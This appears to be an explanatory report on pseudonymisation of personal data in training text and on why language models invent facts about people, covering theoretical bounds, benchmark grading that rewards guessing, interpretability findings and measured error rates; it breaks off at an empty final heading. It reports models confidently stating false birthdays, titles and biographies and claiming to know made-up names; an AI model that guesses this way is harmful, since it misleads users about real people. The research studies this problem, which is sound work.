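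Hospitals use the method. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes replacing names, places and addresses in clinical notes so that readers can't tell which names are original. The replacement names matched the patient's gender but not their ethnicity, which could give an attentive reader a clue.

Using the same fake for every mention of a name can expose a real name that a replacement program misses. Suppose a patient named Sandy appears seven times in a note, and the program changes six mentions to Sara but misses the seventh. Anyone who knows that the program always uses the same fake can work out that Sandy is the real name. Osborne and colleagues therefore compared consistent replacement with two alternatives. One draws a new name at every mention. The other in effect tosses a coin each time to decide whether to repeat the last fake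 or draw a new one, which might turn six mentions of Sandy into Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria. When the fakes vary, a real name that slips through once or twice looks like one more fake.

One study simulated detection errors on real clinical records. It counted a document as leaking if it contained more missed mentions of a real detail than repeats of the most frequent fake. When the detector missed 0.1% of details, 27.1% of documents leaked with consistent replacement and 0.1% with the coin-toss method, which varies the fakes. When it missed 5%, the figures were 94.2% and 57.7%. These results depend on that definition of a leak, and the study did not test whether people could spot the real names. Still, they give developers a privacy reason to vary the fakes, even though this makes a document less coherent.

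The argument can also apply to models trained on the text. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* recommends replacing details rather than removing them, partly to protect against attacks on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language programs. If the training text contains fakes, someone who extracts a name and a diagnosis from a model cannot be sure that the two belong together. But this protects people only if the attacker knows to doubt what the model produces. An ordinary user who trusts the answer may believe something false about a real person.

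### Do fakes keep text more useful than placeholders?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prefer fake details because they think placeholders make a text less useful, but they do not test this in their description of CuratorKIT. They also say they follow the approach of MIMIC-III, a large public collection of hospital notes, but MIMIC-III uses placeholders.

Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, made an early comparison of fakes and placeholders, using models that are now old. They replaced the names of people, places and organizations in about 287,000 news articles, trained a model to summarize the articles, and scored its summaries by how many words they shared with reference summaries. The model trained on the original articles scored 42.8. They used two conventional detectors to find the names. With spaCy, the model scored 41.9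 when trained with fakes and 41.6 with placeholders. With Flair, it scored 40.3 and 39.1.

Flair missed 2.5% of people's names and spaCy missed 23%, so Flair changed more of the text, which may explain the lower scores. In a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, all the models scored within one point of each other. This is unsurprising, since names rarely affect whether a review is positive.

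The researchers also trained a classifier to tell altered articles from originals. It was almost perfect when the fakes came from lists (an F-score of 97 to 98 out of 100) and less accurate when ChatGPT chose them (75). Fakes can clash with their context. The researchers point out, for example, that the United States never had a president named John Smith. A language model might use similar clues to treat altered text differently. The record of a private person like Tennick contains fewer such clues, because the model has learned nothing about her that the fakes could contradict.

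Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, came closer to the relevant comparison. They made a second version of about two million MIMIC-III notes, replacing the placeholders with realistic fakes. They drew surnames from US census data in proportion to their popularity, dates at random from 2010 to 2022, and ages at random from 1 to 110. Where they had no suitable list, they used a clinical language model to generate the fakes.

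They then continued pretraining two sizes of RoBERTa, an English model, and two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual one, separately on each version. Both models fill in missing words and do not write answers. They then fine-tuned every model to find personal details in a different set of medical records. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many details a model found with how often it was right, averaged over the types of detail.

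| Model | Pretrained on placeholders | Pretrained on fakes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, base | 97.66 | 97.49 |
| RoBERTa, large | 98.40 | 98.20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 96.88 | 97.24 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 97.69 | 97.99 |

Fake details helped the multilingual models slightly, but the large English model did slightly better with placeholders. The difference for the small English model was not statistically significant. The large English model trained on fake details was more likely to mistake medical terms and company names for places. These results only weakly support the idea that fake details are more useful.

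A small demonstration in the same study is more relevant to invention. The researchers replaced each placeholder in text from the hospital notes with a blank and had both versions of the large RoBERTa model fill in the blanks. For the name of a doctor delivering a baby, the model trained on placeholders gave an asterisk, and the model trained on fakes gave "Jones". For an admission date, the first gave a bracket and some stray digits, and the second gave 9 September 2011. Neither version of the notes contained the real name or date, so the second model's specific answers could only be guesses.

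This supports the first two claims in the suspected chain, that a model learns surrogates as probable continuations and learns to fill a gap with a specific detail. It doesn't show that training on fake details is worse than training on real ones. A model trained on the unaltered notes would probably also have produced a common surname, and the researchers had no such model for comparison. They published only a few examples, and the task didn't allow the model to leave the blank empty.

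Neither Yermilov and colleagues nor Landes and colleagues checked whether their models made true statements about real people, so a model could do well on all of their tests and still invent Tennick's birth date.

### What public training sets replace

The personal details that developers replace in large public collections of pretraining text are mostly contact details. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that the developers of FineWeb, a collection of more than 18.5 trillion tokens of English web text, find email addresses and public IP addresses by searching for strings that match a pattern. Their description of the data, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, gives the exact replacements. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of a Swiss open model treated its training text, and *The German Commons* (2025) describes how 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text were treated.

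| Training text | Details replaced | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Email addresses | One of two generic addresses |
| FineWeb | Public IP addresses | One of six randomly generated addresses |
| Apertus | Email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers | Visible markers |
| German Commons | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card numbers, bank account numbers and web links | Generic strings |

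FineWeb's fake email addresses consist of "email" or "firstname.lastname" at a domain reserved for examples, so a user would probably recognize one as fake if a model repeated it. Its fake IP addresses look real. No machine responded at any of them when the developers made the dataset, but someone could start using one later. The German Commons developers publish their list of replacement strings, so anyone who prefers placeholders can find the strings and change them.

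Pattern matching works for email addresses because they all have a similar form, but it works less well for other details. FineWeb's developers left phone numbers unchanged because the patterns matched too many other numbers, and the Apertus developers left mathematical text and computer code unchanged for the same reason. Names have no fixed form. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, warns that names and phone numbers may remain in that data.

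Tennick's example record contains no email address, phone number or account number, so the FineWeb and Apertus replacement steps would leave it unchanged. If a model trained on such text invents a biography for her, the false details did not come from those steps.

Leading laboratories disclose less about their training text. OpenAI describes masking personal information, and Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but neither is pseudonymization. Documented uses of realistic fake names are mainly in medical records, tools for disguising prompts, and toolkits for preparing fine-tuning data, such as CuratorKIT. A developer could use the same software on pretraining text without announcing it.

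### What European law means by pseudonymisation

Under Article 4(5) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), pseudonymisation means processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, typically a table linking each pseudonym to a real name. The organization must keep that information separate and protect it. Yermilov and colleagues note that the GDPR recognizes pseudonymisation as a way to reduce the risk of re-identification, but for their research they define it as finding sensitive details and replacing them with realistic substitutes.

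A method can meet one definition without the other. If a hospital replaces a patient's name with "Subject 4471", removes the other identifying details and stores the key securely, it has pseudonymised the record in the legal sense but not in the other, because the code doesn't look like a real name. *Veil-Then-Reveal* can meet both definitions, because its fakes look realistic and a secret key can reverse them.

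Changing only Tennick's name to Greta Hollin would probably not count as pseudonymisation under the GDPR, because the remaining details could still identify her without any key. If a developer changed those details too, and nobody could trace the record back to her by any reasonable means, the law would treat it as anonymous rather than pseudonymised. In both cases, the legal test is whether the record can be linked to Tennick, not whether a real Greta Hollin now appears to have a fraud conviction.

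## Why do models invent facts about people even when the training data is true?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different false title and a wrong year. DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard and Llama placed it at MIT, but Kalai completed it at Carnegie Mellon.

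Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained only on true statements will still invent some facts, and that how much it invents depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. A model trained on fake details has this same baseline of invention, so only inventions beyond the baseline are evidence that the fake details cause invention.

### Judging whether a statement is valid

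The proof starts with judging whether a statement is valid, a task that seems easier than writing. Half the statements to be judged are true ones from the kind of text the model trains on, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can sort them because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is accepted if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364.

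Kalai and colleagues show that a model that sorts the list badly must also write false statements:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the list sorted wrongly) − V/E − κ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. V is the number of valid responses, which for a birthday is two: the right date and "I don't know". κ (kappa) is miscalibration. To calculate it, add up the probabilities the model gives to all statements above the cut-off, and compare the total with the share of real text that those statements make up. (The original formula uses δ for miscalibration, but this has nothing to do with the δ in differential privacy.)

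Suppose the training text never gives Orla Tennick's birthday. With no other clues, a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off. It rejects every date, including the right one, and so sorts half the list wrongly. κ is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. Random guessing is actually wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time.

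Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words. A model can therefore reject a misspelling it has never seen, and it rarely produces one.

### Facts that appear only once

If a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, the singleton rate is 20%.

This number estimates how much the text leaves out. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, roughly 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind should be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen and can only guess.

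For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − κ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, ln is the natural logarithm, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The third term allows for chance in which statements appear in the training text, and it shrinks as the text grows. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a million birthday statements, the model must be wrong at least 7.7% of the time. With 100 million statements, the minimum rises to 18%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, uses the simpler rule that a 20% singleton rate leads to at least 20% invented birthdays, which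 is approximately right for very large texts.

They also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. With 100 million statements, some calibrated model is wrong at most about 20.1% of the time. It memorizes every birthday in its training text, even those stated once, and guesses the rest. The bound therefore doesn't imply that a model must get Tennick's birthday wrong if one document mentions it. Real models often fail to learn a fact from a single mention, so they may invent more than the minimum.

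### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that all the training statements are true, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, and fake details would violate the first one.

The bound also assumes that κ is small, which is likely after pretraining. If the statements above the cut-off had too much or too little probability in total, scaling that probability up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training would tend to do so. This is consistent with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

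A model can avoid inventing facts by abstaining. If it always answers "I don't know", it never states a false birthday. Its miscalibration, κ, is then large, because ordinary text usually gives a date where the model gives none, and a large κ takes the bound below zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a finished chatbot should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Its stated confidence can still match how often it is right.

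A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. Models rarely misstate national capitals, which appear often in their training text. Publications also tend to appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other publications, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

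The result builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this theorem contains two separate claims: that calibrated models invent facts at all, and that they do so at roughly the rate at which unseen facts occur. One form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative when the training text is large enough. Another form avoids this by assuming that no unseen statement is much more probable than the others. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays, which are spread fairly evenly over the year, but less so for employers or home towns, because a person's name or profession makes some guesses much more likely to be right than others.

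### Changing how often facts repeat

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by changing how often true facts appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the item before it. Each model trained on 10,000 real film records, which listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Some records appeared many times and others only once. Each model then generated 10,000 records of its own.

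As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted direction, and the bound allows for the slower rise in false records because miscalibration rose too. Models this simple can also mix up records that share an item. For example, if one director made two films, the model can follow the first film's director with the second film's genre and year.

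The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 fictional biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. They counted a statement as false if it disagreed with these biographies. Singleton rates in the training data ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, models trained on data with fewer singletons invented less, and also learned faster.

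Repeating some of the examples reduced invention further. In one run with a singleton rate of about 28%, the researchers trained T5-small normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. Invention fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same. Without the repetition, that accuracy kept improving slowly, but invention stayed high.

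This result is less useful for someone like Tennick than it sounds. The 40% reduction was in biographies where the model could choose whom to write about. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes the model favor facts it has learned well, so it may invent less simply because it writes about familiar people more often. When a user asks about Tennick, the model doesn't have that choice. The effect also depended on when the repetition happened. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, early repetition reduced invention by 8–10%, but late repetition increased it.

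Repetition also conflicts with privacy, because names that appear more often in the training text leak more often.

A test on newer models suggests that singletons encourage new answers, both correct and false. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. They counted a combination of elements as a singleton if it appeared in only one training example. When they tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on materials it had not seen, a higher singleton rate led to more correct new formulas and more false ones.

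Patterns in chemistry make some new guesses correct, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. A model that starts to go beyond its training text more often will therefore nearly always be wrong about birthdays it has not seen. The study shows that true training data can affect how often a model produces something new, though it did not test questions about people.

### Why guessing survives later training

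Fine-tuning has made models invent less, but they still do it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at Tennick's birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers reviewed were graded this way, and the other gave partial credit for uncertainty.

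Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they can end up choosing a model that guesses over one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

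The researchers also tried a simple way to make four leading models of the time invent fewer facts. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and the net score is accuracy minus the share answered wrongly.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Net score, no check | Net score, with check |
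|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but improved its net score. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's net score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model could adjust how often it guessed. But it did not adjust enough at stated penalties of three or nine points, where all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better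 by never answering.

These results show that accuracy scores discourage at least one way of reducing invention. They don't show how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from developers pursuing those scores, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in a summary for OpenAI's website that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Grading rewards guessing whether the birthdays in the training text are real or fake. An experiment comparing models trained on real and fake details should therefore fine-tune both the same way. Otherwise, differences in how they learned to answer could hide the effect of the fake details.

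### When a familiar name stops a model from declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the mechanism that determines whether a chatbot answers a question. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They searched for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these affected one another. They then strengthened or suppressed some features to see whether the answer changed.

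The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt was not in the usual chat format. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it replied that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in chats, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them.

A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered correctly. When the researchers activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the "known" features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes responded with words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Underspecified". Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features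 that mark people and things as known or unknown and affect whether a model judges it can answer.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact a user wants. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when asked about a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, whose name it apparently did not recognize.

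If other chatbots work similarly, they may be less likely to invent facts about a completely unknown person than about someone slightly known. A model might decline to give Tennick's birthday if her name never appeared in its training data, but invent one if her name appeared in several articles that didn't mention her birthday. Replacing real names with fake ones could have a similar effect if a fake name appears often enough to become familiar, although Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

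The evidence comes from selected examples in one model, and the tracing method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They also had to make large changes to features, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, suggests a different order of events. For each question, the researchers compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, just before it produced its first word. On average, the models favored answering on 27% of the questions that had no answer.

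A model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In these models, the tendency to answer built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers. The main push toward abstaining came after that and was often too weak to reverse that tendency. Strengthening the parts that promote abstention reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the models also abstained on 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%.

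The models' internal activity contained better information about when to answer than their behavior suggested. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to decide whether to answer by reading the activity of the parts of the model involved in that decision. The program was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models, and it abstained on only 12.7% of answerable questions.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name seems to switch off the model's default of declining to answer. In the ten open models, a late push toward abstaining fails to overcome an earlier tendency to answer. Both explanations could be true, because the studies used different models and questions. Many questions in the newer study were about a supplied passage that lacked the answer, so a familiar name would not have had the same role. Both studies found internal signs that the models lacked an answer,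 but the models sometimes gave one anyway.

### Errors about people a model knows

Missing knowledge does not explain every false statement that models make about people. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose between two similar scientists based on a description that fitted both except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups using GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

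The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, and models often got these right but still chose the wrong scientist. Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association from pretraining can outweigh the decisive detail. One of their examples describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The description fits Enrico Fermi, not Albert Einstein, but a model may still answer "Einstein" because so much text connects him with relativity.

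The models had to choose between two people in this test, so it doesn't measure how readily they would invent an answer when they could decline. But it shows that the singleton rate cannot account for every false statement. A model that has learned the truth about Tennick could still confuse her with a better-known person who has a similar background.

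## How often do current models get facts about real people wrong?

How often models get facts about a person wrong depends mostly on how famous the person is and whether the model can search the web. In October 2026, three commercial models gave the right occupation, age bracket or country for 87% to 99% of the celebrities they recognized. On harder questions about people, three OpenAI models from 2025 were wrong 36% to 53% of the time without web search. These tests leave out people about whom little public information exists.

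### Two ways to count errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about people. It gets 60 right, says "I don't know" to 10 and gets 30 wrong, so its overall error rate is 30%. But there were 40 questions it couldn't answer correctly, and it guessed wrongly on 30 of them, or 75%. The overall rate tells a user how often to expect a false answer to questions like those in the test. The 75% is a better guide to what the model would do if asked about Tennick, because it describes behavior when the model lacks the fact. (It is approximate, since a model can know a fact and still give the wrong answer, as Hu and colleagues found.)

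Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, answered 60.1% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page about Anthropic's tests of the model. It got the remaining 27% wrong, which is about 68% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

OpenAI's PersonQA test asks for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI said the test "aims to elicit hallucinations", according to BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why*, so its error rates are probably higher than those for everyday questions. The results below without web search come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and those with search come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming every remaining response was an abstention.

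| Model | Web search | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |
| o4-mini | No | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 56% |
| o3 | Yes | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 71% |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | 94.3% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 75% |

The two measures rank the gpt-oss models differently. The larger model has the lower overall error rate because it answered almost twice as many questions correctly, which left fewer to guess on. But when it didn't have the right answer, it guessed more often than the smaller model. A developer can therefore lower a model's overall error rate by teaching it more facts, without making it guess less often about people it has no information on.

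### What web search changes

Search removes most errors on PersonQA by supplying the answer. Even with search, o3 and ChatGPT agent failed to answer 3% to 6% of the questions correctly. In those cases they usually gave a wrong answer rather than none, about as often as the gpt-oss models did when they failed without search. This comparison is rough because it uses so few questions.

The gain from browsing is similar when models write whole biographies. FActScore measures the share of false claims in these biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, shows rates of 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates of 1.0% to 5.7% for five of those models.

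All of this depends on finding a page about the right person. A search for Tennick might return nothing, or a page about someone else with her name.

The difference is even larger on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. The gpt-oss models got 78% to 91% of its questions wrong without search, while o3 and ChatGPT agent got 5% to 8% wrong with it. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When OpenAI checked ChatGPT agent's answers by hand, it found cases where the model's research had turned up possible flaws in the key, such as facts that may be wrong on Wikipedia.

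SimpleQA is a poor measure of personal facts, though. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* breaks down a newer 1,000-question version by topic and answer type. The questions cover politics, science, sports, geography and other subjects, and only 20% have a person as the answer. The original questions were also chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4, so the error rates are high by design.

### Models from late 2026

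Developers now publish fewer results that bear directly on facts about people. The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no PersonQA or SimpleQA results. OpenAI instead reran conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

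Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes tests on general factual questions, answered without search. The new model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested personal facts more directly. They gave three models the names of 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia articles, each name on its own. The models first said whether they recognized a specific person, then chose the person's occupation from 16 categories, age from five brackets and country of residence from six options. They were told not to guess and could answer that they couldn't tell. The accuracy figures below cover only the people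 each model recognized.

| Model | Recognized | Occupation right | Age bracket right | Country right | Invented names it claimed to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 97.1% | 87.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 87.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 91.3% | 98.1% | 87.2% | 14.5% |

Country was the hardest to get right, partly because famous people may live in one country, hold citizenship of another and come from a third. Some of those errors are therefore disagreements about which country to count. The categories make the test easy, because a model can pick the right age bracket without knowing the year of birth.

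The last column is more worrying for people who aren't famous. Gemini and GPT identified 14% to 20% of the researchers' made-up names as those of specific people. A few of those identifications could be correct, because the researchers excluded only the names of fairly notable people. But if a model treats an invented name like Greta Hollin as familiar, it may be more likely to supply details about her.

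In a second test, Wang and Song gave the models short texts about ordinary people with a celebrity's name, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". They asked the models to identify the person's occupation using only what the text stated or clearly implied. Claude and Gemini always replied that they couldn't determine it. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the rate to 29.3%. A one-sentence reminder that the person might just share a famous name lowered it to zero.

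The model makes this error by attaching a true fact it has learned about one person to another, without inventing anything. This is the reverse of a name collision. When the researchers used made-up names in the same texts, GPT-5.6 Luna never supplied the matching celebrity's occupation. Explicitly letting a model answer that the information isn't in the text seems to work well for unfamiliar names, at least when the task is to label a text.

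### Which facts a model holds about whom

All of Wang and Song's subjects are famous, so their results provide little evidence about how accuracy falls for less famous people. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, compared better-known and lesser-known people. The aim was to help people find out what a model has learned about them if they want a company to erase their data.

Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem from Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. WikiMem covers 243 kinds of fact about people, from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions, with about 5,650 sentence templates for stating them. For each kind of fact, it also includes 100 values taken from other people to serve as wrong answers.

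The method compares how strongly a model associates each value with a name. Let L(name, value) be the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a sentence such as "Orla Tennick lives in Westmere", so that a lower L means a more probable sentence. Staufer corrects this for what the model would predict about a generic person and about people with similar-looking names:

score = [L(generic, value) − L(name, value)] − average of [L(generic, value) − L(similar name, value)]

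Staufer gives both corrections full weight, so the generic terms cancel, leaving the average L for the similar names minus L for the real name. A fact counts as memorized if the true value scores highest among the candidates.

Suppose a model gives "Westmere" a probability of 2% after Tennick's name and 0.5% after similar names such as "Arlo Tennick". If we ignore the words shared by every candidate, Westmere's score is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If "Carrow" has a probability of 10% after all of these names, its score is zero. The method then counts Westmere as memorized, even though the model would name Carrow five times as often. A high score shows that the model has linked a fact to a name, but the model may not state that fact when asked.

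Staufer chose 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one, based on Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The tests covered occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship, each in 11 wordings. Staufer reports results for nine open models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the true value first in 38.8% of wordings for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known people. Across all nine models, the figure for the lesser-known group ranged from 4.4% to 22.4%.

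These rates depend heavily on how strict the count is. When one successful wording was enough to count a fact as memorized, Llama 3.1 8B had memorized more than 80% of the facts about well-known people. Larger models didn't always memorize more facts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 18.7% for lesser-known people, lower than the smaller version. But when larger models had memorized the true value, they tended to favor it by a wider margin.

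Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, which most private individuals lack. All the prompts were in English, and there is much less evidence on how errors about people vary with language. Staufer cites earlier work in which translating a prompt changed what a model revealed, and Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but neither gives an error rate for personal facts.

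### A professor checks his own biography

The simplest way to test a model on someone obscure is to have that person check the answers. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), software researcher Martin Monperrus gave 33 model versions the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements. He queried the models through their developers' or hosts' APIs and does not mention using web search.

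Thirteen versions, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false statements. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. The errors were details that make a biography look well researched: a birth date, a thesis topic, a doctoral supervisor, an earlier university and a research award.

A model can make no errors without knowing much about him, because counting errors but not true statements favors models that write little. GPT-5-nano's response had no errors, but it was also the shortest, at one-eighth the length of the longest. One Qwen model replied only that there was no widely recognized figure with his name.

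Monperrus considers himself representative of average people because he isn't widely known. But he is a professor with publications, software projects and a university page, and he believes nobody else has his name. A private person would have less written about them and would often share their name with several others. The audit used one person and one prompt, so it can't establish an error rate, but it shows that some recent models invented specific details about a real person while others didn't.

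### Memorized, guessed, invented or copied

None of these studies can fully tell whether a model remembered a correct detail or guessed it from the name, a problem Luo and colleagues showed with email addresses. In Wang and Song's second test, all three models often inferred gender from first names, even though they were instructed to abstain if the text gave no evidence. Staufer's correction for similar names addresses part of this problem. But it compares the real name with scrambled versions, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe, and scrambling can remove the clue that made a guess possible. If a surname suggests that someone is Polish, the model may link "Polish" more strongly to the real name than to the scrambled ones, even if it has learned nothing about the person.

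Wrong answers are just as hard to trace. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) describes *PsiloQA*, a multilingual test that includes a question about Lillian Richter, an American lithographer. Wikipedia says she was born in 1915, but a model answered 1932. It may have made up the year, confused her with another Lillian Richter, or learned it from a page that was wrong.

A claim about a person can be false even when several models agree on it. GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b both gave Monperrus's birth year as 1978, but he was born in 1981. Two Grok models and gpt-oss-20b falsely credited him with a grant from the European Research Council. The models could have learned these errors from the same source, or each could have produced a similar guess. Such grants, for example, are common among successful European researchers.

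Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, list several reasons besides invention that models get personal facts wrong, including wrong or outdated training text and facts merged from people with the same name. They reviewed widely cited surveys of privacy in language models and found that none mentioned the accuracy of personal data. They also cite a study in which models that were supposed to hide private details in a text sometimes replaced them with plausible made-up ones.

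One proposed baseline is that an ideal model should preserve the information it has seen, and that only departures from that information should count against it. By that standard, repeating the fake birth date it learned for Tennick does not count against a model, because the error was already in the training text. Researchers need to know what the training text said to tell a repeated error from an invented one.

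### What developers disclose

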